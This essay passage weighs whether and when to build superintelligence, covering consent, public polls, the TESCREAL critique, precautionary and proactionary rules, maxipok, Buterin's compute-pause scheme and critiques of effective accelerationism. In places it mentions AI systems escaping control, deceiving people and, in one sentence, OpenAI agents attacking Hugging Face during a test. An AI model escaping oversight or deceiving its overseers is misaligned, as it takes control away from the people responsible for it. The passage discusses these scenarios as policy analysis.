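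These observations are compatible, because someone can care very little about how many people live in the year 5000 and still mind a great deal if nobody does. Even a small concern for later generations can move the best launch date by decades, so it matters what people think about this.

### Who could consent, and to what

Children can't give informed consent, and about 30 per cent of the people alive are under 18. If only adults vote, a majority of the world's population would require the votes of roughly 70 per cent of adults. Parents normally decide for their children, but they are supposed to act in the child's interest, so a dying father may not volunteer his healthy daughter for a dangerous operation that would save him.

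The old and the young also want different launch dates in Bostrom's model. If the risk is 30 per cent and safety progress is 10 per cent a year, only people with fewer than about 22 years left to live should want to launch at once. Most people have longer than that, so a purely selfish electorate would vote to wait. Parents who also voted on their children's behalf would increase the majority.

Future people can't vote either, and on the person-affecting view they have no claim to a vote. One of Bostrom's critics pointed out that, by his reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a faint chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. That is a reason for the living to consider their descendants, but it doesn't provide a way to get their descendants' consent. A vote among the living would protect future people only if enough voters chose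 to protect them.

It is also unclear how much people must know before their consent counts. The polling firm Public First found that 44 per cent of Americans hadn't known that leading AI laboratories were trying to build a superintelligence. Those people can hardly have agreed to it. But consent can't depend on knowing the true risk, because even experts don't know it. Patients can consent to a drug trial with unknown dangers if the doctors admit this, and voters could likewise consent if they learned what the experts disagree about.

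A University of Maryland survey about a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons suggests how this might work. It presented Americans with arguments for and against such a treaty. Majorities of 60 to 64 per cent found the arguments against it convincing, 74 to 81 per cent found the arguments in favour convincing, and 74 per cent ultimately supported a treaty. Respondents could see the merits of both sides and still reach a decision. Superintelligence would be a harder subject, because much of the argument is about a system that nobody has built.

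If launching AGI requires consent, More could fairly ask why banning it doesn't. A treaty that stopped AGI might take away some old people's only chance of living much longer, without their consent. But requiring consent mainly protects people from what others do to them. It doesn't entitle them to a treatment that endangers everyone else. A dying woman may reasonably try an unproven drug if she alone bears the risk, but not if it might kill everyone in her city.

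A ban still needs the democratic authority of any law, particularly if governments would enforce it by bombing data centres. There is some reason to require more for a launch, because voters who decide to wait can change their minds next year, but nobody can reverse an extinction. Old people will rightly answer that they may not be alive next year, and no voting rule would fix this.

### What the polls found

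In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a poll alongside a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The pollster, Bryson Gillette, questioned 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" (in effect, superintelligence) that mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". Their views on how such AI should be developed were as follows:

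| View | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only once it is shown to be safe and controllable | 34% |
| Ambiguous, in the pollster's classification | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |
| Everyone else | 4% |

(The figures of 34, 11 and 4 per cent come from subtraction and may be a point out.)

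The Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the survey, reports in its summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), that 64 per cent of respondents want no superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or want none ever. The figure is accurate but combines two quite different views. About half of respondents would accept superhuman AI now or once someone had shown it to be safe, so getting consent doesn't look impossible.

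The institute also reports that only 5 per cent support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", but those people chose "as quickly as possible". People who preferred normal business processes might also have thought they were choosing the status quo, so support for it could be from 5 to 16 per cent. Tegmark's claim in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" is worse, because it counts everyone who was undecided or chose normal business processes as an opponent of a race.

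Other results suggest that respondents hadn't fully worked out their views. When asked about policies one at a time, 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause, so at least 37 per cent supported both. Those positions are compatible if the pause comes first. But 52 per cent of people working in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, while heavy regulation was the most popular approach in the same group, so a few must have supported both. And 23 per cent of all respondents called the potential extinction of humanity a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some may have thought extinction too unlikely to matter, but others were probably confused by the wording.

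Bryson Gillette reports that people who knew more about AI were warier of it. Of those who scored high on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72 per cent wanted superhuman AI never or only once safe, compared with 49 per cent of those who scored low. Part of this gap may come from how the firm measured knowledge, because the quiz gave credit for believing that AI can already deceive people and resist being shut down. The result is therefore uncertain evidence that informed people would refuse consent. People who described themselves as experts were more favourable than average.

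The poll asked about two aims that transhumanists share. As reasons to develop superhuman AI, 58 per cent of respondents approved of "ending disease, aging, and death" and 53 per cent approved of expanding human capabilities and consciousness. Many people evidently like these aims but don't accept the present way of pursuing them. However, the poll covered the general public, so it can't show whether more transhumanists agree with More or with Yudkowsky.

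In an earlier YouGov survey, conducted in September 2023 for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, 63 per cent of 1,118 American voters favoured regulation to prevent superintelligence altogether, according to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*. Two years later, when respondents could also choose to wait for proof of safety, only 30 per cent said "never". Opinion may have changed a little, but the extra option probably explains most of the difference.

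Several 2026 polls came from news organisations and research centres that don't campaign on AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February, 63 per cent of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 per cent thought the pace about right, 2 per cent thought it too slow, and 16 per cent weren't sure. In October, a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found 64 per cent for "too fast", 27 per cent for "about right" and 8 per cent for "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Concern about speed is one of the more reliable findings, because its share hardly changed even though almost no one in the second poll was recorded as unsure, but it is about AI in general.

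Answers about extinction depend much more on which question is asked. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent were "concerned" about a potential threat to human survival. Within weeks, an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll found that only 33 per cent saw a "high risk" of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Both results can hold, because a person can worry about something without thinking it likely. A CBS News poll in September found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, according to the title of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). But *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which more than half of American voters opposed companies building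 superintelligent AI.

Häggström's test concerns the whole world, but these polls cover one country. In Russia, an online survey of 1,800 adults in November 2026 found that 18 per cent thought fears of losing control of AI definitely justified and 41 per cent thought them probably justified. Komsomolskaya Pravda's report, *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), rounds the 59 per cent total up to "more than 60". Older Russians were the most worried, whereas in the United States younger people tend to be the most worried. Americans and Russians together make up about 6 per cent of humanity, and attitudes elsewhere could be very different.

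There is good evidence that Americans haven't consented to the race to build superintelligence, but much less about what they would consent to. None of these questions specified the size of the risk or included longer life as a benefit of taking it, as Bostrom's model does. When asked who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, Americans most often chose international scientific organisations and national regulators, with companies in fourth place. They don't necessarily want to decide by referendum.

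### The TESCREAL critique

Some critics think a small group shaped the debate long before anyone polled the public. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, modern cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means the online community around Yudkowsky's writings, effective altruism is the movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermism gives great weight to the far future. In an April 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies overlap, with shared founders and shared roots in twentieth-century eugenics.

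Gebru and Torres say that accelerationists promise AGI will bring utopia and "doomers" warn it will bring extinction, but both groups treat it as the most important thing in the world. Many doomers, they say, then conclude that responsible people must build it first. Gebru and Torres argue that people use these claims to justify building systems without a defined purpose, which the two consider inherently unsafe. They also say the claims distract people from harms AI does now, such as biased decisions about members of minorities and environmental damage.

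There is good evidence that these people form a network. Bostrom, Hanson, More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky knew each other from the same mailing lists and organisations in the 1990s. Häggström's account of the industry also fits part of the critique. In it, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's founders partly distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each group thought the world would be safer if it built superintelligence itself instead of leaving it to someone else.

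The evidence for a single ideology is weaker. James Hughes, a transhumanist sociologist, and Eli Sennesh call the TESCREAL idea a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles. Ozy Brennan, writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine linked to effective altruism, says Torres misunderstands these philosophies and takes thought experiments out of context. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist website LessWrong, says he has never met a cosmist. These critics mostly belong to the movements under attack, but Seth Lazar, a philosopher of machine intelligence, also finds the concept "highly polemical" and says it ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder".

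Hughes and Sennesh are right that the members disagree. Pearce's negative utilitarianism has little in common with Bostrom's concern for vast future populations, and More and Yudkowsky disagree about whether anyone should build superintelligence. But even without a shared doctrine, a network can influence which questions people ask by supplying the vocabulary, the institutions and many of the best-known speakers on both sides.

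The link with eugenics has some basis too. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, later served as president of the British Eugenics Society. This is a good reason to ask who would control human enhancement and whose lives its advocates consider worth improving. It doesn't show that today's transhumanists want coercion, which would conflict with their Declaration's respect for individual rights. The strength of the argument that a superintelligence might kill everyone also doesn't depend on who first made it.

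The hostility between AI ethics and AI safety is older than the acronym. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls a November 2022 talk in which Aaronson said that people in the two fields "despise each other". The public is less divided. In the ABC poll, 73 per cent of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, 65 per cent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and about a third saw a high risk of extinction. A debate about only utopia and extinction would therefore leave out much of what people fear, but those who fear extinction are far too numerous to dismiss as a small circle of ideologues. On whether to build AGI, Gebru and Torres seem closer to Yudkowsky than to More, since they object to building it at all.

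## Choosing a rule for acting under uncertainty

Bostrom's formula can give a launch date only if we know how large the danger is and how fast safety research reduces it. Nobody has measured either, so people fall back on rules that seem to need less information. Four of these rules come up often in this debate, and we can compare them using a hypothetical laboratory that is ready to start a training run. Its scientists expect the resulting system to speed up medical research, but they also think there is a 5 per cent chance that nobody will be able to control it. Some outside experts consider that figure absurdly high, and others far too low.

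### The wording of the rules

Under the precautionary principle, people should hold back an activity that threatens grave harm without waiting for proof. The idea seems to come from the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, and it spread through environmental treaties without an agreed wording. In the weak form found in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason for "postponing cost-effective measures" where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". The Wingspread Declaration, from the late 1990s, is stronger because it covers any threat to health or the environment, serious or not. It calls for precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not established scientifically" and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

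More's *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) quotes both texts to attack them. It also includes a third version, which would allow a new technology only with scientific proof that it will do no harm. More gives no source for that wording, and an argument against that version has little force against Rio.

He devised the proactionary principle as a replacement, after a 2004 summit of the Extropy Institute that Vita-More chaired. The first draft, by More, in *The Proactionary Principle*, version 1.0, had seven parts. The 2005 version promises nine and lists ten:

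- Freedom to innovate: this freedom is valuable, so the burden of proof falls on "those who propose restrictive measures".
- Objectivity: rely on explicit forecasts and disinterested experts.
- Comprehensiveness: consider all reasonable options, including doing nothing, and count what people lose by giving up a technology.
- Openness: consider everyone the decision may affect, and let them contribute.
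- Simplicity: use methods no more complex than necessary.
- Triage: deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones.
- Symmetry: treat technological risks on the same basis as natural ones.
- Proportionality: restrict an activity only if the harm is both probable and severe, and count the harm for less if people could adapt to it.
- Priorities: put human life before other species, immediate threats before distant ones, more certain threats before less certain ones, and irreversible effects before passing ones.
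- Renewal: set a trigger for looking at the decision again.

The first item on the list favors innovation, at least in the sense that the innovator wins when the evidence is unclear, even though More wrote in 2006 that the principle is biased against neither innovation nor caution.

Bostrom proposed "maxipok" in his 2002 essay on existential risk. It means maximising the probability of an okay outcome, which is any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He offered it as a rule of thumb for people trying to help humanity as a whole, and didn't claim that it was always right. He gave the utilitarian argument for it in "Astronomical Waste".

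The 2002 essay also recommends differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, rather than speeding up or slowing everything. For example, Bostrom wanted defences against nanotechnology weapons in place before many countries had such weapons.

Buterin's version began as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) agreed that technology could make the future far brighter, but argued that its direction matters as well as its speed and that the pursuit of profit won't automatically lead it in the right direction. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) spells the idea out as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". His main addition to Bostrom's rule is political. He wants defences that don't require people to hand more power to a central authority, because he thinks free societies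 do best where defence is easy.

His example is a pandemic in 2042. Pocket devices detect the virus from a single breath, buildings already filter their air, and any modern medical centre can make the vaccine from published instructions. The disease dies out within two months, although only about 60 per cent of people follow the basic advice to wear a mask or stay home.

### What the laboratory should do

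| Rule | What the laboratory should do | Evidence needed | Who bears the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution, weak form (Rio) | Take any safety measure worth its cost, including delay | Grounds for fearing serious or irreversible harm | Not specified |
| Precaution, strong form (Wingspread) | Hold off | Evidence that the run is safe | The laboratory |
| Proactionary principle | Go ahead with proportionate safeguards, unless the danger is shown to be both probable and severe | Objective forecasts of the harm and of the benefits lost by waiting | Whoever wants to restrict the run |
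| Maxipok | Go ahead only if this lowers the total risk of existential catastrophe | The total risk with the run and without it | Nobody in particular |
| Differential development, including d/acc | Seek the medical benefits from safer tools, and build defences first | Which technologies protect more than they threaten | Not specified |

Under the weak precautionary principle, disagreement among experts doesn't justify doing nothing, because losing control of a powerful system could be irreversible. But the principle doesn't settle whether a laboratory should delay for a year. The laboratory still has to decide whether the delay is "cost-effective", which requires widely disputed estimates.

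The strong form avoids this problem by leaving out the people who would die while the laboratory waited. Max More objects that its supporters worry about the harm technology might do but not about the harm nature already does, such as killing people through disease. If the strong form applied to waiting as well as to going ahead, it would rule out both, because waiting also threatens human health.

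The proactionary principle takes the harm of delay into account, but its parts can conflict. Suppose that the new system would save five million lives a year, and that a year of safety work would cut the chance of losing control from 5 to 4 per cent. If an uncontrolled system would kill all eight billion people alive, the safety work would save 80 million lives on average. Waiting would save more lives on average than it lost unless an uncontrolled system had less than a one-in-sixteen chance of killing everyone. Max More tells people to prefer the measure with "the highest expectation value", which here probably means waiting. They also can't discount the harm on the grounds that people would adapt to it, since no one would be left to do so.

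But he also puts proven threats before hypothetical ones and immediate threats before distant ones, which favours the patients. The principle has no rule for which part should prevail, so people who applied it honestly could reach opposite conclusions. With evidence this poor, the outcome would depend largely on who has to prove their case. His principle puts that burden on the critics, who couldn't meet it on such disputed evidence, so the run would go ahead. The Wingspread wording puts it on the laboratory, which couldn't meet it either, so the run would stop.

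Under maxipok, the 5 per cent figure isn't enough to decide whether the laboratory should go ahead. It should if going first would prevent a less careful competitor from starting a run with a 10 per cent risk, but it should wait if going first would only make the competitor hurry. The patients barely affect the decision in either case.

### More and Wood on learning from mistakes

*Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) compares the precautionary and proactionary principles as guides for policy. It distinguishes people who want to act and fix problems along the way from those who want to solve the problems before acting. Max More is in the first group because he thinks people learn by trying things.

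In a 2023 essay, *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*, he applied this outlook to AI and asked people who fear it to consider how much good it could do. He also quoted the writer Rohit Krishnan's eight conditions for an AI catastrophe, which include that the system can act in the world, escapes control, has an alien morality, improves itself and deceives people. If all eight must hold, people can multiply their probabilities to find the risk. The result is about 0.4 per cent if each probability is 50 per cent, but about 43 per cent if each is 90 per cent, so the method doesn't guarantee a small number. Multiplying them also assumes that the conditions are unrelated. A system that deceives people is probably harder to control, so the true risk could be higher.

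David Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, accused More of offering only a choice between stopping AI and rushing towards its benefits. Wood compared humanity to travellers who see a fertile valley beyond a dangerous river. They could look for a better place to cross, or build a bridge. He also thought More should add risks instead of multiplying them, since AI could go wrong through a design flaw, a hacker, an unforeseen situation or a clash with other AI systems. If each of four separate routes to disaster has a 2 per cent chance, the total risk is nearly 8 per cent.

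Wood also objected to More's account of regulation. More had argued that precautionary rules prevent people from learning by forbidding trial and error. Wood replied that regulators could allow mistakes that would cause only local "harm", from which people can learn, and be much stricter where a mistake could cause global "ruin".

More answered three days later in the comments. He denied wanting speed without safety, and pointed out that he had proposed holding the creators and users of AI liable for damage, with product recalls and insurance. He admitted that multiplying the probabilities had made him uneasy, and agreed that adding makes sense for the full range of AI risks. But he still thought a list of necessary conditions mostly suited the scenario in which AI destroys humanity. He conceded less on regulation. He expected a central AI agency to follow its own incentives or fall under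 the industry's influence, and cited the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a classic example of harmful regulation.

Both are partly right about the arithmetic. Estimating the total risk means multiplying the probabilities of the conditions within each scenario, allowing for how they are related, and then combining the risks from different scenarios. Wood himself doesn't only add risks, because he expects a catastrophe to need at least two things to go wrong together.

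More's warning about regulatory agencies is reasonable, but liability can't fill the role he gives it. Liability depends on a victim who can sue and a company that can pay. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and no company or insurer could pay for a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity. The threat of lawsuits would therefore give a company much less reason to prevent the worst outcomes than to prevent ordinary accidents. Wood's distinction between harm and ruin fits these facts better. More's principle could accommodate that distinction because it gives priority to irreversible effects, but only if that priority outweighed its preference for addressing proven threats.

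More could reply that AI is unlikely to bring sudden ruin. In 2025, he began a series of essays on the Singularity with *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* in June and *The Non-Singular Singularity* in August. He argues that old business systems, slow organisations, differing regulations and people's distrust will limit how quickly AI changes the world. He doubts that human-level AI would lead straight to something vastly superior, and expects a "surge" of progress instead. *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, an older exchange, also contrasts a surge with an instantaneous break with the past. In the August essay, More asks whether people could keep accelerating change without an intelligence explosion.

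A reader of that essay doubted that change was accelerating. American productivity grew by 110 per cent between 1950 and 1985, but by only 79 per cent over the next 35 years. These figures are evidence against steady acceleration, but weaker evidence against a sudden break, which wouldn't show in the earlier trend.

If More is right, people will have time to correct many mistakes. But most of his brakes slow the use of AI by businesses and the public, and a system that escaped from its laboratory could do harm without being adopted. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, for example, happened during a test, so slow adoption gave no protection. Trial and error is a bad way to find out whether anyone can control an AI system, though it is a good way to learn how doctors should use a medical one.

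### What maxipok leaves out

Maxipok avoids that mistake because it gives priority to preventing irreversible loss. It covers more than survival, since a permanent tyranny also counts as an existential catastrophe. But it doesn't rank a wonderful future above a barely acceptable one, and it gives no weight to deaths in a disaster from which humanity recovers, unless the disaster makes a later existential catastrophe more likely.

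*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom's 2002 definition for excluding such disasters and so setting the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high". A critic writing for the IEET, a transhumanist think tank, also thought a catastrophe was much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it. The critic called Bostrom's approach to risk "precautionary rather than proactionary", since he tries to prevent the worst outcome instead of looking for opportunities in radical change. This describes maxipok fairly, but it is a strange objection when the worst outcome is extinction, because nobody would be left to take those opportunities.

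A more serious problem is that the rule doesn't distinguish between acceptable futures. Forethought's *Better Futures* argues that improving the future people get if they survive is a priority comparable to making sure they survive. Suppose, in an invented example, that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving but would then achieve only a tenth of the good it could. The expected value is 8 per cent of the best possible. Raising the chance of survival to 90 per cent would increase this to 9 per cent, while doubling the quality of the future would increase it to 16 per cent. But improving the far future may be much harder than preventing a disaster, and Forethought warns that some ways of doing so might conflict with reducing existential risk.

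Bostrom could answer that permanently achieving only a tenth of humanity's potential is itself an existential catastrophe. But this makes the rule depend on the quality of the future again, so people would have to agree on what a good future was before they could say whether an outcome was acceptable. Maxipok was attractive partly because nearly everyone agrees that extinction is bad.

Maxipok can also justify taking part in the AI race despite its dangers. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) opposes "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that companies that take alignment seriously, and their staff, should stop whatever others do. He calls a global pause "Plan A" and thinks it offers the best chance of survival. If the world fails to agree on one, his "Plan C" is for these companies to get as far ahead as possible, use up their lead on safety research, and release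 superintelligence just before less careful competitors catch up. This resembles Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replied in November that Plan C is "basically the exact same thing" as a nationalist race for dominance. In both, people who consider themselves the good side hurry to build something dangerous before the bad side does. This is a little unfair to Alexander, who wants people to work as hard as they can for Plan A and keep Plan C as a backup. But Buterin's objection has force even against a backup. As summarised in EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he says that if several laboratories adopted Plan C, each might come to see the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat. Their attempts to win the race safely would then make it faster. So a laboratory that applies maxipok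 has to account for how its own run affects everyone else, which is hard to estimate and easy to get wrong in its own favour.

### Telling defence from attack

Buterin would rather ensure that nobody has a decisive lead. EconoTimes reports that he wants defensive AI tools spread widely. It says he also suggests a "transparent sandbox" that would divide a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, among several countries so that no single organisation could easily control the whole model. He is also sympathetic to companies that publish their weights for anyone to use.

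The distinction between defence and attack is hardest to draw when developers publish a model's weights. A system that finds flaws in software helps banks repair them and thieves exploit them, and its makers can't take the weights back if thieves exploit the flaws before banks repair them. Buterin wants technologies that are naturally better for building and protecting than for destroying. Air filters easily meet this standard, but a general-purpose AI doesn't, because so many of its abilities help both attackers and defenders.

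The training run in the example is hard to classify for the same reason. It could lead to protection from disease, but it could also produce a system that threatens everyone. Buterin's d/acc can still guide the laboratory, since he prefers AI that works as a tool under regular human direction to AI that acts largely on its own. Wood similarly argues that people could defeat ageing by extending the biotechnology and AI they already have, without superintelligence. If either is right, the laboratory could get much of the medical benefit from a narrower system. But if the cures need the general system, differential development provides no way to decide how much danger to accept for them.

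People also have to keep choosing protective technologies when dangerous ones pay better. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the approach depends on people applying its criteria for generations, even though incentives usually shape a culture. To change the incentives, Buterin proposes public funding for defensive projects that can't support themselves and liability for people whose AI causes harm. He would also consider making the owners of equipment that an AI takes over liable, to give them a reason to secure it. That could improve security, but it would make some victims of an attack pay for the damage.

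Buterin has lately put more weight on slowing down. According to *Crypto Bubble Check* (Frances, 2026), he wrote on X on 8 November 2026 that slowing data centre construction was probably good. He reasoned that better algorithms would let today's data centres do in four years what bigger ones could do in two, and that the world needs the extra time to prepare for cyberattacks and biological threats. He also expected a year's delay in AI to set science back by much less than a year, because other things also limit research. This fits Amodei's account of slow experiments and clinical trials. If it is true, holding back the training run would lead to fewer deaths than its scientists expect. But Buterin's 2025 essay also warned that the harm from delaying technology in general is "hard to overstate", so even a small loss in medicine matters.

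### Whether restraint requires tyranny

Any rule that requires a laboratory to wait needs a way to handle one that refuses. Max More thinks that only an authoritarian regime could enforce a ban. He had a similar worry in 2006, when he warned that global regulation could impose the most restrictive policies on everyone. He preferred industry standards, public report cards and pressure from investors. These might improve most companies' behaviour, but they wouldn't stop one that was determined to go ahead.

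Buterin also fears central control. He mentions Bostrom's scenario in which everyone has to wear a "freedom tag" that streams sound and video for machines to check. Buterin objects that the central authority is often the source of the danger. For example, he notes that research funded by several governments may have caused the Covid pandemic. He also expects governments to exempt their own armed forces from any safety law, although he thinks the military is the most likely source of an AI disaster.

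He still thinks limited restraint is possible without such surveillance. If liability proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received fresh digital signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so nobody could secretly exempt an army's chips. The scheme would not affect ordinary laptops.

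This is a good answer to the claim that restraint must mean watching everyone, because it requires control over a small number of factories and large data centres rather than over what people do at home. Power would still be concentrated, since any one of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's advanced AI by refusing to sign. But refusing would stop everyone at once, which makes this power harder to abuse than a power to choose who may continue.

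The length of the restraint makes a large difference. Buterin calls his scheme a stopgap because he thinks laptops will probably be able to do in about five years what supercomputers can do today. A pause of a year or two could therefore leave ordinary people alone. Unless progress in hardware and algorithms also stopped, a ban lasting decades would have to cover smaller and smaller computers, which would make More's fear of an authoritarian regime much harder to dismiss.

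## Testing the accelerationist case

Accelerationists would reject even a pause of a year or two. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* calls accelerationism an "overdue corrective" to years of gloom in Silicon Valley. The best-known accelerationist movement is effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", which the physicist Guillaume Verdon announced on Twitter in May 2022 under the name Beff Jezos, baffling many who saw it. Two months later, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, gave the movement a theory based on physics. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, argued more simply that growth and free markets have made people better off and that AI will continue this.

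The movement began partly as a reaction to people who worry about AI. Verdon recalled in a conversation with Andreessen that he and his friends bonded over mocking effective altruists, AI safety and others who "seek to control our lives" (diyhpl.us, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, 2023). Benjamin Noys, the critic who coined the term "accelerationism", wrote in e-flux (2025) that the decay of online platforms had removed some of their "utopian charge" and left a more vitriolic scene. Andreessen's firm still promotes his manifesto. On 1 January 2026 it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a discussion from the month the manifesto appeared.

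### What physics favours

Beff Jezos and bayeslord start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation". England proposed that matter driven by an outside source of energy can rearrange itself so that it absorbs and dissipates more of that energy. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder). They see life, intelligence and capitalism as successively better ways of doing this, and argue that people should therefore follow the "will of the universe" towards bigger and cleverer civilisations.

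The word "exponentially" has a basis in a real result, the Crooks fluctuation theorem. In simplified form, it gives the odds of a process against those of the same process run backwards:

P(forward)/P(backward) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the entropy that the forward process produces and k is a constant of nature. Burning a log produces a lot of entropy, which is why nobody sees smoke and ash turn back into a log. But we can't use the formula to predict whether anyone will light the log. It can lie in a shed for decades, although burning it would produce far more entropy. England's proposal goes beyond this theorem, but it concerns how some driven systems organise themselves and falls far short of a law that civilisations must grow.

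Entropy is also a poor stand-in for intelligence. The Sun gives off about twenty trillion times as much power as humanity uses, so anyone who valued entropy for its own sake should prefer another star to another civilisation. Beff Jezos and bayeslord avoid this conclusion by appealing to turning energy into "utility" and spreading "the light of consciousness". These aims are more attractive, but they come from the writers' own values rather than from thermodynamics.

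One reader of their essay replied with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines because, he says, the universe wills that her body return its nutrients to the soil. The story works because people don't generally think a natural process is good just because it is natural. A contributor to the online discussion *What are some good critiques of e/acc* complains that e/acc supporters answer this objection by saying it is pointless to fight the universe because you would lose. That answer replaces a claim about what is good with a prediction of who will win.

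### Popper's objection to siding with the winner

Karl Popper thought it a dangerous mistake to believe that history has a fixed course, a view he called "historicism". He attacked this belief in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, which he wrote in New Zealand during the Second World War and called part of his "war effort", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Quillette's *The Open Society and Its New Enemies* (2025) traces this belief from the Apostles awaiting the second coming of Christ to Marxists awaiting the collapse of capitalism.

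Popper devoted a chapter to the moral theory of historicism. Some Marxists reasoned that every age has the morality of its ruling class, that the workers would rule next, and that people should therefore adopt the workers' morality. Popper called this reasoning "moral futurism" and thought it no better than the view that whoever holds power now is right, since it only replaces present power with future power. Someone in 1940 with excellent evidence that the Nazis would rule Europe for centuries would still have to decide whether to help or resist them, and the forecast would give her no reason to think they were right.

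Popper had nearly made the mistake himself. As a teenager in Vienna in 1919, he was briefly a communist, until police shot several unarmed young demonstrators. He was horrified to realise that he had accepted a creed that justified such deaths with a supposedly scientific prophecy. He was still fairly generous to Marx. SuperSummary's study guide to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* explains that Popper read Marx's attack on capitalism as a moral condemnation of something close to slavery. On that reading, Marx had moral reasons for wanting capitalism to end, apart from his predictions.

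Popper was writing about Marxism, so applying this criticism to AI is a new step, and it fits some accelerationists better than others. It fits the advice to follow the will of the universe, and the prediction by Beff Jezos and bayeslord that people will one day see attachment to the human form as they now see the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. Even if they do, they could be wrong. The criticism hardly applies to Andreessen when he defends growth by pointing to cheaper food, longer lives and vaccines, because those are reasons to want growth whether or not it will prevail.

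The best accelerationist reply is that a society that gives up growth may lose out to one that doesn't, leaving nobody to defend what it valued. People who care about freedom or kindness therefore have to care about strength too. This is a good reply, and it avoids the error Popper described because it doesn't claim that strength makes anyone right. But it justifies growth only as a way to protect something else, so it is a weak reason to build a system that might kill everyone and destroy what growth was meant to protect.

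### Markets and mistakes

The case for markets is much stronger than the case from physics. Andreessen relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek's "knowledge problem", which is that the information needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people and no planner can collect it. Prices let people act on it anyway, and sellers who misjudge their customers must change or go out of business. Beff Jezos and bayeslord add that regulators use crude models of systems too complex to predict, and that a hierarchy fails badly when the people at the top are corrupt or misinformed.

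History mostly supports the accelerationists' view that governments know too little to run an economy. But forbidding one dangerous activity takes much less knowledge than planning everything. A government can stop factories from dumping mercury in rivers without knowing how many shoes the country needs. And if people can't control systems they can't understand, as accelerationists argue, that is a reason to hesitate before building one cleverer than they are.

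The two also cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which says that average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more. Suppose half of a population leaves one offspring each and the other half leaves three, for an average of two. In the next generation, three-quarters belong to the more fertile type, so the average rises to 2.5. If everyone had left two, the average would have stayed at two. The analogy is that a society should let people try many things and copy what succeeds.

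That is good advice when a failure only bankrupts a company, but not when it could cause what Wood calls global ruin. "Fitness" also means only success at spreading, and by that measure cigarette companies were extremely fit for most of the twentieth century.

Popper's views partly support the accelerationists. He distrusted grand plans and recommended "piecemeal social engineering", small reforms whose results people can observe and correct. Someone who agrees with him should oppose central planning of the AI industry, but also be very wary of releasing a superintelligence, which would be a large change and hard to correct.

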